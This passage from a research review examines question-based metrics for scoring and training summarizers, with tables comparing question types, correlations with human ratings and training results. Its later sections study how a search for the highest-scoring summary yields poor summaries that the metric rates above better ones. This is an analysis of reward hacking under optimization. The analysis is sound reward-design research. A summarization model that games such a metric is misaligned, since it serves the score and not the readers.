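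Scialom and colleagues write each question with beam search, which looks for the most likely wording. They tried random sampling to make the questions more varied, without success. The generator therefore produces the same questions each time it processes a document, so getting fresh ones during training would require selecting answer spans at random.

Deutsch and colleagues chose short noun phrases as answers for their metric, QAEval, after the test in which these covered 91% of the marked content and named entities covered 57%. Part of the gap is due to the number of questions, since the noun phrases gave 28.8 per summary and the entities gave 11.7. Taking the longest noun phrases gave 17.3 questions and covered 77%. The average entity question covered more content than the average noun-phrase question, but this doesn't prove that names are the better target, because extra questions of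 any kind increasingly repeat earlier ones.

In the same test, 21% of the noun-phrase questions asked for something outside the marked content, such as the city where attackers had struck several churches. The texts were human summaries, which already left out most of the details, so a rule that turns every noun in a full article into a question probably produces a far higher share of questions about marginal details.

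The rule also leaves some information untested. Every question is about an argument of a predicate, meaning a person, thing or place that takes part in what a verb describes. Deutsch and colleagues say their generator cannot produce more abstract questions, such as ones about the types of conflict that have occurred. The questions don't test information inside an answer phrase either. For example, a sentence about the arrest of a Turkish novelist leads to a question about who the prisoner is, but not one about the novelist's nationality.

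The wording of the questions seems to matter less than their subject. Deutsch and colleagues compared model-written questions with their own for the same answers, and found that the model copied most of the source sentence into the question. Asked to write a question about the person behind an election lawsuit, it began with the dates of the lawsuit and the inauguration. Yet when scores from each set of questions were used to rank summarization systems, the model's wordier questions had a higher rank correlation with human ratings, by 0.05 or more, perhaps because the extra keywords helped the reader find the answer.

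### The questions these generators learned from

QuestEval's question generator and question-answering model were both trained on two collections of human-written questions, SQuAD and NewsQA. For SQuAD, crd workers wrote questions about a Wikipedia paragraph while viewing it. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reports that 19.8% of the answers are dates or other numbers, 32.6% are names of people, places and other entities, and 31.8% are common noun phrases. Only 3.7% are whole clauses, which people usually use to give reasons.

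The question writers for NewsQA saw only the headline and highlights of a CNN article, and other workers then looked for the answers in the full text. In *NewsQA*, Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) report that 12.7% of the answers are dates and numbers, 28.4% are names, 22.2% are common noun phrases and 18.3% are clauses. Clauses are about five times as common as in SQuAD. News and encyclopedia articles differ in many ways, but one plausible cause is that people ask less about details they cannot see. Unlike the NewsQA question writers, a question generator always has the full text.

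QuestEval selects answers by rule before its trained model writes the questions, so these percentages do not determine which answers it selects. They do influence how it phrases the questions and which answers its reader can find, and therefore which questions pass the filter for wrong answers. A model that learned to choose its own answers from the same data would reflect the percentages more directly.

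### What prompted models ask

Large language models don't need a rule for choosing answers. *Can LLMs Design Good Questions Based on Context?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025; later renamed *Can LLMs Ask Good Questions?*) sampled 256 Wikipedia passages and had each model write four questions per passage. GPT-4o sorted the questions into ten types. Human annotators agreed with the model in over 80% of the cases they checked, though this figure covers the paper's automatic judgments in general, not the sorting specifically.

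The comparison uses two sets of human-written questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Trivia enthusiasts wrote the TriviaQA questions before anyone looked for supporting text. For HotpotQA, crowd workers wrote questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. The table merges the ten types into five groups and gives the percentage of questions in each. The models' figures come from a prompt that asked for self-contained questions about the passage without specifying what they should ask about.

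| Source of questions | People and places | Specific facts and figures | General knowledge and categories | Comparison and confirmation | Description, outcome, order or cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (human) | 46.4 | 10.5 | 38.8 | 0.2 | 4.1 |
| HotpotQA (human) | 54.0 | 9.5 | 17.7 | 13.2 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 18.1 | 30.5 | 10.7 | 1.1 | 39.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.6 | 28.6 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 40.6 |
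| GPT-4o | 14.9 | 21.0 | 9.2 | 1.1 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4 | 18.3 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 60.2 |

These models ask about people and places far less often than the human writers did, but two to three times as often about specific facts and figures, so the charge that generators favor names and numbers is only partly true of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the many numbers and entities in the models' training data explain the emphasis on facts and figures, though they did not test this. The largest difference, shown in the last column, is that between 40% and 60% of the models' questions ask for a description, an outcome, an order of events or a cause, compared with about 5% of the human questions. SummaQA's rule cannot produce questions with such answers.

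However, the human questions are a weak standard of comparison. Trivia writers and the workers who wrote HotpotQA's questions wanted short answers that are easy to check, and they were not testing whether a summary had kept the main points of a text. An editor doing that might ask for even more descriptions and causes than DeepSeek-V3 does.

The categories also don't show how many of the questions are "why" questions, the kind that matters most for the pool and the factory. Questions about order or cause make up only 0.6% to 2.0% of the models' questions, but the category for descriptions includes explanations of how or why something is as it is, and the one for outcomes includes consequences. The share of "why" questions could therefore be anywhere from tiny to considerable. The categories don't measure importance either, since a descriptive question can be trivial and a figure can be the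 main news, as the number of jobs lost was in the factory article.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the count with two more neutral prompts. The share in the last column stayed between 37% and 42% for Claude and between 60% and 64% for DeepSeek-V3, so the choice of model makes more difference than the wording of a neutral prompt. A less neutral prompt may have more effect. When their original prompt asked for "short answer questions based on the facts", 58% of GPT-4o's questions fell in the first three columns, compared with 45% to 54% under the neutral prompts. Writing such a prompt to make answers easy to check may unintentionally push the generator toward details.

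All four models date from early 2025 or before. There seems to be no comparable count for models from late 2026, so it is unclear whether they still generate so many questions with numerical answers.

### Long answers and short budgets

Some types of question need longer answers than others. Zhang and colleagues had a model shorten each answer as far as it could without lowering the answer's quality rating. The answers to GPT-4o's questions then averaged 10.4 words, while the stored answers in the two human sets average about two. The average was 13.7 words for DeepSeek-V3, which generates the most questions that call for descriptions. These averages are rough because the model could not shorten some very long answers by much.

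GPT-4o's questions about facts needed 6.8 words to answer, and its questions about descriptions, outcomes, order or cause needed 13.9. If a summary needs about as many words as the shortened answer, the space for one description could answer two questions about facts. A generator that asks equal numbers of both kinds would then still favor facts under a tight length budget, as in the factory example, unless one description often answers several questions. Scoring by word overlap also favors short answers.

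### Habits that differ from model to model

Models also show tendencies of their own when they write questions for other purposes. *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025) compared an instructor's exam questions with ChatGPT questions that had passed the instructor's checks, and found that ChatGPT's were closer to the textbook's wording, with a similarity of 0.21 against 0.14 for the instructor's. If questions for a summarizer have the same tendency, they may give an advantage to summaries that copy phrases from the source, as fill-in-the-blank questions do.

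Search engines can use a model to ask users what a vague query means. In *AGENT-CQ* (2024), clarifying questions from humans averaged 9.7 words, while those from one GPT setup averaged 23.5. Questions beginning with "What specific" came almost exclusively from models. *Characterising LLM-Generated Competency Questions* (2026) examined questions that a formal database of knowledge should be able to answer, and all five models produced their most complex questions for a database on treating depression. The kinds of questions a generator prefers to ask about news articles may therefore not predict those it prefers for medical records or an AI agent's logs.

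### Which part of a document the questions come from

A generator could also ask nothing about whole sections of a document. The human questions in HotpotQA drew mostly on the beginning of the Wikipedia passages, probably because of how the crowd workers did the task. The models' questions came from all parts about equally, with slightly fewer from the beginning and end. But these passages had only about 140 words, and a generator might behave differently with a document of several thousand.

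In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) used longer texts, giving three models the first nine pages of 300 conference submissions. Each model wrote one question per paper as a peer reviewer. Experts rated these questions and a real reviewer's question without knowing which was which. A question could earn one point each for requiring thought to answer, resting on evidence from the paper, and referring to the paper's actual content. The researchers also measured the percentage of words in each question that came from the paper's first page.

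| Source of questions | Average rating (0 to 3) | Questions that require thought | Words from the first page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 1.57 | 54% | 28% |
| o3 | 0.80 | 32% | 17% |
| IntelliAsk-32B | 0.66 | 27% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 | 26% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.05 | 2% | 55% |

Only Qwen2.5-32B, the one model without a reasoning mode, relied heavily on the first page. The others relied on it less than the human reviewers did. Low reliance isn't clearly good for training a summarizer, because the first page contains the abstract, where authors put what they consider most important. A generator that ignored it would probably be worse at asking about the important points. The measure is also crude, since a question full of generic words that don't occur on the first page also scores low.

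The ratings are more relevant to the complaint about details. A question earned no point for thought if it could be answered by quoting the paper or restating a surface detail. About two thirds of o3's questions failed this test, as did almost half of the reviewers' questions. But peer reviewers have a different task from a generator for summaries, because good reviewers ask for things that the paper leaves out. Such questions would be useless as a reward, since the filter would remove them for having no answer in the source.

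Sharma and colleagues trained the question generator in the third row, IntelliAsk-32B, themselves. They first had a smaller model imitate thousands of reviewers' questions. It picked up the reviewers' tone, but its questions remained shallow. They then trained a reward model that predicted the experts' ratings correctly 72% of the time, and used it for reinforcement learning. The resulting generator did slightly better than Gemini and still much worse than people. Training can thus change a generator's preferences before it is frozen, but imitating human questions may not be enough.

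### What models treat as important

A generator may ask about the right things if its underlying model can identify what is important in a document. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes et al., 2025) studied this ability by having 13 models summarize the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, on the assumption that a model drops the least important content first as the summary gets shorter. The documents were 200 abstracts of medical trials, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. These kinds of text are not usually summarized, so the models were less likely to have seen example summaries of them in training.

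To track the content, GPT-4o wrote questions from sample summaries of different lengths. The prompt asked for questions that most documents of the same kind could answer, such as what the main treatment in a trial was. After merging duplicates, the researchers had between 10 and 21 questions for each kind of document. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered each question from the full document and split the answer into single claims. For a question $t$ with the set of claims $A_t$, the score of a summary $s$ is

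$$f(t,s) = \frac{1}{|A_t|} \sum_{a \in A_t} e(a,s)$$

where $e(a,s)$ is 1 if the summary supports claim $a$ and 0 if it does not. A question whose score remains high in very short summaries concerns something the model treats as salient. Since the questions came from model-written summaries, a topic that models never mention could not get on the list.

Even the models' ten-word summaries of medical trials usually covered the focus of the study and the condition under treatment, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results mostly appeared only once summaries reached 100 words. How often a topic occurred in the abstracts did not explain its priority. Only 26% of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but summaries of those abstracts kept this information fairly consistently.

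Each model's priorities were also stable. Trienes and colleagues measured whether repeated summaries from the same model included the same claims, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was about 0.80 for the medical trials and 0.75 for the other documents. Averaged over documents, each model's ranking of the questions was almost identical from run to run, with correlations of at least 0.96. Models from the same company did not consistently agree with each other more than with other models, and larger and newer models had priorities closer to GPT-4o-mini's. If question writing follows the same priorities as summarizing, replacing one strong generator with another may therefore correct fewer errors than hoped.

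Agreement with people was much weaker. Eighteen experts, including three physicians for the medical trials, rated the importance of each question from 1 to 5. The average rank correlation between their ratings and the priorities in the models' summaries was 0.24. GPT-4o scored 0.25, and the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.35. A baseline that filled its summaries with randomly selected content scored 0.22, only slightly below GPT-4o.

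The expert ratings are part of the problem. The experts agreed moderately with each other about meetings (0.60) and medical trials (0.46), but hardly at all about astrophysics (0.16), and no model can match experts who disagree with each other. However, models also agreed only weakly with the experts on meetings and trials. Trienes and colleagues add that the ratings are not a gold standard, because what people rate as important may differ from what they include when they write a summary.

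Where models and experts differed, the models did not always favor figures. All three physicians gave the question about significant statistical results the highest rating, but it scored only 2.5 in the models' summaries when converted to the same scale. In astrophysics, the broader context of a study scored 4.6 in the models' summaries and 2.4 among the experts, some of whom explained that colleagues would already know it. More questions about numbers would have improved the summaries for the physicians, so a preference for figures does harm only where readers care about something else.

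The researchers also had the models rate the questions directly. GPT-4o's ratings correlated 0.53 with the experts' ratings, while the correlation for its summaries was about half that. This is encouraging for generators instructed to focus on key information or to rank their questions, such as the one Nguyen and colleagues use, because these instructions require the same kind of explicit judgment. But the ratings were less stable than the summaries. Even GPT-4o's ratings correlated only 0.76 between runs, and the weakest model's correlated 0.20. The ratings also covered general topics such as "the main intervention", whereas a generator must choose among the many details of one document.

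Newer, stronger models still have trouble picking out what matters. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard it expects of employees. Identifying the key findings was one of their weaknesses in the research tasks. The models had to produce finished work rather than questions, so the test doesn't show how well they would generate questions.

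### From questions to training

None of these audits can show that a summarizer picks up the generator's preferences. They count every question, but a question affects training only if some summaries in a group answer it and others do not. Suppose that all the sampled summaries of the factory article give the company's name and the number of jobs. The questions about these two facts, 45% of the total, have no effect. Of the remaining questions, 36% concern the closing date, 27% the manager, 22% the reason and 15% the help for workers. The reason's share is now almost twice what it would be in an audit of the generator. These shares change as the summaries change, so a single count before training cannot predict how much each kind of question will influence the summarizer throughout training.

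The audits also examined the questions before any filtering for training, and filtering may leave a larger share of questions about names and figures. Trienes and colleagues found that, before training, a summarizer ranks topics almost identically from run to run. A reward that favors dates may therefore take a long time to change the summaries, but this stability would also make even a modest change easy to detect.

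## Scores of existing summaries, and summaries chosen to score high

Counting questions shows what a generator asks about, but not whether the summaries that answer its questions are good. Researchers can study this without training a summarizer, either by comparing the scores of existing summaries with human ratings or by searching for the highest-scoring summary and examining it. Question-based scores agree fairly well with human ratings of existing summaries, but the summaries found by searching for the highest score tend to be rather poor.

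### Agreement with human ratings

Many of the comparisons use *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), in which three experts rated the summaries that 16 systems had produced for 100 news articles. One of the four ratings is *relevance*, the selection of important content from the article. The experts had to lower it for repetition and excess information. Relevance is the closest of the four to coverage, since the experts judged importance for themselves. It was also one of the two qualities on which they disagreed most, even after a second round in which they could see each other's scores.

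In their paper on QAEval, Deutsch and colleagues explain the two usual ways to compare a metric with such ratings. A *summary-level* correlation compares the scores of different summaries of the same article, while a *system-level* correlation compares the average scores of whole systems. Summary-level correlation matters more for a training reward, because GRPO compares summaries of the same document.

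QuestEval's score for content is called *recall*. Scialom and colleagues define it as a weighted average over the questions $q$ that the generator writes from the document $D$:

$$\mathrm{Rec}(D,S) = \frac{\sum_q W(q,D)\,\big(1 - p_{\text{none}}(q,S)\big)}{\sum_q W(q,D)}$$

Here $p_{\text{none}}(q,S)$ is the reader's probability that summary $S$ contains no answer, so the bracketed term is the question's answerability. $W(q,D)$ is the question's weight. If all weights are 1, recall is the average answerability. The full QuestEval score is the harmonic mean of recall and an accuracy score based on questions derived from the summary, so it is low if either is low.

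The weights come from a separate model, the *question weighter*. To train it, Scialom and colleagues generated questions from news articles in the CNN/Daily Mail collection and had the reader look for the answers in the human-written summaries. A question counted as important if the human summary answered it. The weighter learned to predict this label from the question and the article, and $W$ is the probability it predicts. The weighter can weight questions about an article that has no human summary, but only because it was trained on many articles that have one.

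Suppose the weighter gives the six questions about the swimming pool weights of 0.9 each for what closes and the reason, 0.5 for the cost, and 0.1 each for the day, the distance and the councillor. The summary with the reason scores 1.8/2.6 = 0.69, and the Adeyemi summary scores 1.7/2.6 = 0.65. Under equal weights, they scored 0.33 and 0.83. The weights are invented, but they show that weighting the questions can change which summary scores higher.

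On SummEval, the summary-level correlations with relevance, multiplied by 100, were as follows. ROUGE-1 is a standard measure of word overlap with human summaries.

| Score | Correlation with rated relevance |
|---|---|
| SummaQA | 26.2 |
| QuestEval, equal weights | 37.5 |
| QuestEval, learned weights | 39.2 |
| ROUGE-1 with one human summary | 18.9 |
| ROUGE-1 with eleven human summaries | 35.6 |

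QuestEval, using no human summary of the article, did slightly better than ROUGE-1 did using eleven. Its correlation of 39.2 still accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the ratings. QuestEval's lead over SummaQA is more likely to come from its questions about common nouns than from its learned weights or accuracy score. SummaQA's questions cover only names, dates and amounts. The learned weights add just 1.7 points, and recall alone reaches a correlation of 37.6.

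Scialom and colleagues then divided the questions into important ones, with a weight above 0.5, and unimportant ones. The share of questions that were important and answered had a correlation of 37.6 with relevance, while the share that were important but unanswered had a correlation of −33.5. The share that were unimportant but answered had a correlation of −5.7, which is close to zero.

If ten of an article's forty questions are important, a summarizer can earn up to three quarters of an unweighted reward from answers that have almost no relation to how well it selects content. Equal weights still did nearly as well as learned ones on SummEval, possibly because nearly all the rated systems had learned from CNN/Daily Mail summaries and tended to leave out the same minor details. Answers to unimportant questions would then vary too little to affect the ranking. Training on the unweighted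 score could change that, because summaries would include more of these answers wherever they are easy to add.

However, the weighter learns which questions one dataset's editors tend to answer in their summaries, not which questions are important in general. Scialom and colleagues describe what it learns as the policy of that dataset. Those editors included many names, with an average of six named entities per CNN/Daily Mail summary, compared with 0.87 in the human summaries from a 2011 evaluation of news summarizers (Eyal, Baumel and Elhadad, 2019, *Question Answering as an Automatic Evaluation Metric for News Article Summarization*).

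In an example from the QuestEval paper, a guard slips on a manhole cover in front of a crowd of tourists, and the generator produces a question about where the Changing of the Guard took place. The weighter classes this question as important, so a summary that reports the fall but not the palace loses credit. Learned weights can therefore make the score reflect what an editor would include rather than which questions the generator tends to produce, but a hospital or a court would need its own collection of human summaries to learn suitable weights.

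SummaQA, the older metric, looks weaker in system-level results. In *SummEval*'s own comparison, its correlation with relevance was 0.22, only slightly above the 0.16 for summary length and below the 0.29 for the average length of the passages a summary copies from the article. These figures are Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs in the same order in two rankings minus the share in opposite orders.

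### Does adding names raise the score?

Eyal and colleagues provide direct evidence on summaries stuffed with names. Their metric, APES, makes questions by blanking out named entities in a human summary, then counts how many a reader can answer from the summary being tested. They also counted the entities in each summary. Two systems of the time named about 5 entities per summary, compared with 6 in human summaries. But only 2.6 of the 5 were salient, meaning they came from the human summary, compared with 4.9 in the human summaries. The reader answered 38% and 40% of the questions from the two systems' summaries, and 85.5% from the human summaries.

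Adding entities indiscriminately does not close the gap. Eyal and colleagues state that too many entities lower the score, because each one is another possible answer that can distract the reader. They give no separate figure for this, but two of their other results support it. The full article contains far more of the relevant names than any system's summary, yet the reader answered only 61.1% of the questions from it. Shuffling the words of the human summaries kept every name but destroyed the sentences, and the score dropped from 85.5% to 30.9%, below the 45.1% for the article's first three sentences.

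They also built a summarizer to score high on APES. It learned from human summaries which entities in an article are salient, and its search for the best wording included a penalty for summaries that neglected them. The APES score rose from 39.8% to 46.1%, and ROUGE-1 rose slightly, from 39.3 to 40.2. In this case, aiming for a question-based score did not make the summaries less similar to what editors wrote.

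One example shows where the gain can come from. An article reports that the football club Bolton will offer new contracts to three players and that its manager has fined two midfielders. The ordinary summary covers the contracts and scores 0.33. The new one adds two sentences, on the fines and the players' apologies, and scores 1.00. Two of the three questions concern the fine, one for each midfielder, so a single fact with two names in it counts twice. The new summary is also longer, which a fixed length budget would not allow.

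These results count against the simplest form of the worry, that a summarizer could score high just by cramming in names. The reader needs a sentence that connects the name to the rest of the question, but the Adeyemi summary has such sentences. APES also takes its questions from reference summaries, so an editor has already decided which names count. If the questions came from the article under SummaQA's rule, every entity in it could be an answer, and the distinction between 5 names and 2.6 salient ones would disappear. Eyal and colleagues also used a 2016 model as the reader, and a current language model is probably much harder to distract with a few extra names.

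### Newer metrics and longer documents

Newer metrics use large language models to write and answer the questions. Nguyen and colleagues tested their metric, LongSumEval, and the older metrics on several collections of rated summaries. The table gives Kendall's tau between each metric's content score and human ratings of coverage or relevance. LongSumEval appears twice because they ran it with two open models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters.

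| Metric | News (SummEval) | Scientific papers | Reddit posts | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 0.20 | −0.27 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| SummaQA | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| LongSumEval, smaller model | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| LongSumEval, larger model | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

With the larger model, LongSumEval is the best or joint best in every column, and on government reports it reached 0.52, compared with −0.36 for QuestEval. Its gain over SummaQA is small for Reddit posts and zero for news. SummaQA does surprisingly well there for a 2019 metric whose questions cover only names, dates and amounts. This suggests that such questions can be a fair guide to the quality of summaries when the summarizer was not trained on them.

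The figures are uncertain, though. The scientific papers had summaries from only 12 systems and the patents from only 6, so a few swapped ranks would change the result. The 0.44 for scientific papers is not statistically significant. SummaQA's 0.50 on news is more than double the 0.22 in *SummEval*'s own comparison, and QuestEval ranks below SummaQA here but above it in the study by Scialom and colleagues. These discrepancies are probably due in part to how each team combined the scores.

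The number of questions also affects the correlation, but neither using more questions nor keeping only a few top-ranked ones is consistently better. For scientific papers, 3 to 6 questions gave a correlation of 0.67, 9 to 15 gave 0.39, and 12 to 18 gave 0.58. For news, 9 to 15 questions worked best.

Checking the questions themselves is more useful for judging a reward. Three people examined 450 questions from the larger model and agreed that 92% asked for key information, but they found that only 60% of the sets of questions covered all the key aspects a summary should address. Nguyen and colleagues set the model's sampling temperature almost to zero, which makes it produce nearly the same questions every time, so fresh questions at a higher temperature might cover some of the missing aspects.

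### Searching for the highest score

Correlations describe how a metric ranks existing summaries, but reinforcement learning moves a summarizer toward the highest-scoring summaries, which may be unlike any of the existing ones. Deutsch and colleagues searched directly for high-scoring summaries in their 2022 paper on evaluation without human references.

Their argument begins with what a summarizer does. Given a document $x$, it assigns a score to each possible summary $y$, usually a probability, and a search procedure looks for the $y$ with the highest score. A metric that needs only the source and the summary also assigns a score $M(x,y)$ to each pair. So it too has a best summary for every document,

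$$y^* = \arg\max_y M(x,y)$$

and differs from a summarizer only in that nobody has supplied the search procedure. Metrics that use a human reference are different, because the reference is not available when a system has to write the summary. If the goal is to score high on $M$, then the ideal system is already known: it is $M$ itself with a good search. Any real summary that is better than $y^*$ will score lower than $y^*$, however good it is.

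In machine translation, Deutsch and colleagues took a metric that scores a translation by its probability under a translation model, and searched for translations that scored high. One of the German sentences, "Doch er ist nicht krank, er hat nur einen mächtigen Kater", means that a man is not ill but has quite a hangover. "Kater" can also mean a tomcat, and the search produced a sentence in which he has one powerful cat. This mistranslation scored −0.4, well above the correct human translation at −1.6.

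For summaries, the search used QuestEval with its learned weights. It built each summary from the article's own sentences, first adding the sentence that raised the QuestEval score most, then the one that raised it most in combination with the first, and so on up to a fixed number of sentences. This *greedy* procedure does not guarantee the best combination, but on both SummEval and REALSumm, another collection of rated news summaries with 25 systems, its summaries scored higher on QuestEval than those of any system.

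On REALSumm they were also among the lowest on ROUGE-2, which counts the pairs of adjacent words that a summary shares with the human-written one. The human summaries scored lower on QuestEval than the summaries from nearly all the systems. Deutsch and colleagues suspect the weighter is the cause. It was trained on the same CNN/Daily Mail summaries as the systems, so it may respond to signals that the systems learned to produce and that human writers do not need.

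A further test supports the idea that QuestEval compares every summary with the one it would score highest. The test replaced the human references with the greedy summaries and used QAEval to score all the systems against them. The resulting scores correlated with ordinary QuestEval scores at 0.88 on average. In this sense, a summarizer trained on QuestEval would learn to produce summaries like those a simple search can already find.

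No one rated those summaries, so it is unclear how bad they were. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that they used reference-based metrics instead, because a fair comparison would have required new ratings for all the systems. These metrics are a weak substitute for human ratings. On SummEval, ROUGE-1 with a single human reference summary correlated with relevance only half as well as QuestEval did. Reference-based metrics are also biased against good summaries whose content differs from the reference.

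A metric that scores human summaries below those of some systems may be right, because expert raters have done the same. In *SummEval*, experts gave the human summaries from CNN/Daily Mail an average of 3.77 for relevance. They rated ten of the seventeen systems in the paper's table higher, including one that copies the first three sentences of the article, which averaged 4.14. But a metric that ranks nearly all systems above the human summaries goes further than the experts did.

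However, QuestEval's score for a summary chosen to maximize QuestEval is not evidence of the summary's quality, so even a weak independent measure is more informative. The greedy summaries went from first place on one measure to near the bottom on the other, which is hard to explain by small errors in ROUGE. The search probably found mediocre summaries, but human ratings would be needed to show how mediocre they were, or whether they had too many names and figures. Deutsch and colleagues did not examine that. The search could also only copy whole sentences, whereas a trained summarizer can write a sentence like the one about Ruth Adeyemi, which fits five answers into a few words.

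In LongSumEval, Nguyen and colleagues search in another way, by giving a language model the questions its summary failed to answer and having it revise the summary to address them. For patent summaries that answered fewer than 60% of the questions, the average score rose from 0.43 to 0.79. For scientific papers it rose from 0.37 to 0.60. But the same evaluator that supplied the missed questions also scored the revisions, the prompt asked for conciseness but set no word limit, and no people rated the new summaries. Because the summaries were selected for their low scores, some improvement was also likely anyway.

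In one collection, the scientific papers, the low-scoring summaries became less accurate as they answered more questions, falling from 0.75 to 0.71 on LongSumEval's own accuracy score. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a model looking for missing content in a long document sometimes retrieves material from the wrong context. The revisions show that a question-based score is easy to raise. That is useful if the questions are the right ones, which the revisions can't establish.

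### Why a good correlation is not enough

The factory article shows how a reward can correlate with coverage overall and still favor the wrong summaries. Its six facts allow 64 summaries, from an empty one to one with all six. Across these 64, the expected reward correlates with coverage at 0.72, a far stronger correlation than any metric in this field has with individual ratings. But among the fourteen summaries that are exactly 16 words long, the correlation is −0.08.

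Both calculations use the same reward. Across all 64 summaries, those that contain more information score higher on both measures, which accounts for most of the agreement. When every summary uses its full length budget, that variation disappears and the summaries differ only in which content they include. The summaries in SummEval had no length limit, so some of the correlation there may also come from differences in how much information they contain.

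Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, give a simpler illustration. If a test consists of professional writing and ungrammatical nonsense, a grammar checker will agree with human judges almost perfectly, but it would be useless for telling two competent writers apart. Durmus and colleagues found a similar problem in two reference-free metrics that check whether an article supports a summary without using questions. Over all pairs of systems, the metrics picked the more accurate one about 80% of the time, but so did a count of how much text each summary copied. Among the systems that were accurate without copying much, the two metrics were right only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. A metric the researchers then trained to ignore copying reached 59%.

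Question-based scores also have trouble ranking closely matched summaries, such as those in a GRPO group. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, found that QAEval agreed with people much less when they compared only systems with similar scores. The usual correlations include many pairs of a strong system and a weak one, which almost any metric ranks correctly. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, found that metrics give conflicting rankings within any narrow range of scores, whether high or low, perhaps because the summaries there are so alike.

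A reward with weak agreement can still be usable, because random errors cancel out in training and only systematic errors do lasting harm. A correlation coefficient doesn't distinguish between the two. A metric with large random errors and one with a small, consistent bias toward dates can both have a correlation of 0.4, but the second is more dangerous to train on.

Training can also produce a kind of summary that was missing when the metric was tested. Large language models introduced such summaries. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) showed people summaries of recent news articles from GPT-3 and from two systems whose training had included standard summarization datasets. People strongly preferred GPT-3's summaries, although these scored about 7 points lower on a version of ROUGE. Metrics that don't use references, including question-based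 metrics of accuracy, also failed to rate them properly. Nobody had trained GPT-3 against those metrics, so a change in the style of the summaries was enough to make the metrics fail.

GPT-3's summaries of CNN articles used names and numbers less often than those of BRIO, the best specialized system of the time. GPT-3's had 10.5 named entities per 100 words, including dates and percentages, and BRIO's had 12.9. On an article about mortgages, BRIO began with the average rate, 5.09%, and the week it applied to. GPT-3 gave no figures but wrote that rates were well above the previous year's, that many buyers could hardly afford a home, and that the central bank was raising interest rates to control inflation.

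Goyal and colleagues did not test whether people liked GPT-3's summaries because they were less dense. They were also longer, averaging roughly 68 words compared with 58 for the other summaries. Multiplying density by length gives about 7 entities per summary for both, so GPT-3's readers got nearly as many names and figures, with more explanation around them.

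## Training experiments on summarizers

The clearest test of whether a summarizer picks up its question generator's preferences would be to train one and count the names, dates, figures and reasons in its summaries before and after training, at a fixed length. No published experiment seems to have done this. Five studies from 2018 to 2021 trained summarizers with questions or with blanks to fill in. Where people judged the summaries, they found them more relevant or more informative than those of the same model without this training. But the systems are old, four of the five rewards included something besides the questions, and only one study did not use human summaries.

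### Questions about the names in an article

*Answers Unite!* comes closest to rewarding a summarizer with source-derived questions alone. Scialom and colleagues took their questions from SummaQA, which blanks out names in the source text. The reader was BERT, an early language model, trained on SQuAD to answer questions. SummaQA's rule for choosing names is frozen, so it produces the same questions every time it is given the same document.

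Before training anything, the researchers checked which scores agree with human ratings. They used ratings from the earlier study by Paulus and colleagues, in which crowd workers rated three systems' summaries of 100 news articles for readability and relevance on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives each score's rank correlation with these ratings. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with the human-written one.

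| Score | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| F1, reference-derived questions | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Reader confidence, reference-derived questions | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| F1, source-derived questions | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Reader confidence, source-derived questions | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Reader confidence on source-derived questions did best on both ratings. Oddly, it beat confidence on reference-derived questions, even though an editor had in effect chosen what those were about. This may be because an article contains many more names than its summary, so the score averages over more questions and is less noisy. Reader confidence may also partly measure clear writing, because BERT probably does badly on garbled sentences. The ratings can't settle this, since readability and relevance correlated at 0.77.

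Scialom and colleagues then looked for the weighted sum of scores that best predicted the ratings, taking the geometric mean of readability and relevance as the target. The result became their reward:

$$r = 0.8576\,\text{ROUGE-L} + 2.274\,Q_{\text{conf}} + 0.6413\,Q_{F1}$$

$Q_{\text{conf}}$ is the average reader confidence and $Q_{F1}$ the average F1 score, both on source-derived questions.

The summarizer was a small neural network that had already learned to imitate the human summaries in the CNN/Daily Mail collection. Further training gave equal weight to the reward and to continued imitation. In three runs, half of the training texts came without human summaries. These texts were social media posts, articles from the collection's validation set, or articles from its test set. Imitation and ROUGE both need a human summary, so the reward for these texts came only from the questions.

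Three English speakers rated the summaries of 50 test articles. The last two columns give the scores on the blanked-out names, multiplied by 100.

| Further training | Readability | Relevance | Reader confidence | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 7.07 | 5.82 | 40.1 | 14.9 |
| ROUGE-L only | 2.14 | 5.48 | 37.9 | 13.6 |
| All three scores, equal weights | 5.94 | 6.34 | 41.0 | 16.1 |
| All three scores, learned weights | 6.96 | 6.21 | 41.4 | 15.2 |
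| Learned weights, plus social media posts | 6.60 | 6.26 | 41.5 | 15.8 |
| Learned weights, plus validation articles | 6.40 | 6.75 | 41.8 | 16.2 |
| Learned weights, plus test articles | 6.89 | 6.80 | 42.1 | 16.2 |
| Human summaries | 7.27 | 7.40 | – | – |

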